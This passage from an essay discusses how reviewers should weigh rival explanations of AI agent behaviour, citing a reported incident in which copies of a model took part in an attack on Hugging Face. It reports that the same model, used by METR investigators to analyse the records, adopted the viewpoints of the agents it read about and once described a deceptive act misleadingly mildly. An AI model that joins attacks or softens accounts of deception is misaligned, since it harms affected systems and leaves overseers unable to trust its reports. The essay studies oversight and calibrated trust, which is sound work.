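The case that incoherence itself does harm rests on inference. A reviewer might give an agent wide access because she thinks it is only a program, then ignore its clean record because she thinks a schemer would have faked it. Each decision follows from the belief behind it, but together they leave the agent with wide access and its record unused. A consistent reviewer would have either limited the access or read the record. None of the reports on the Hugging Face incident attributes OpenAI's missed warnings to this kind of inconsistency.

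Rival readings can also help, if reviewers treat them as hypotheses and divide their confidence between them. Research on ape language went wrong partly because the trainers had only one explanation in mind, and the mistake came to light when Terrace considered a more mundane one. METR's investigators also kept two readings of GPT-5.6 Sol in mind. They used it to analyse the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and it once described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that the account was misleading. They caught this because they were prepared to see the model as both useful for analysis and unreliable in its accounts. These views are compatible, and holding both is a way of calibrating trust in the model.

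Even so, comparing explanations takes time, and a reviewer can't always wait. An investigator's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot", while a commenter suggests the system may simply have been trying very hard to finish its task. Either of them could have cut off the agents' access before arguing about the motive. The motive matters more when OpenAI decides how to train the next model and what evidence it would need before giving that model the same access.
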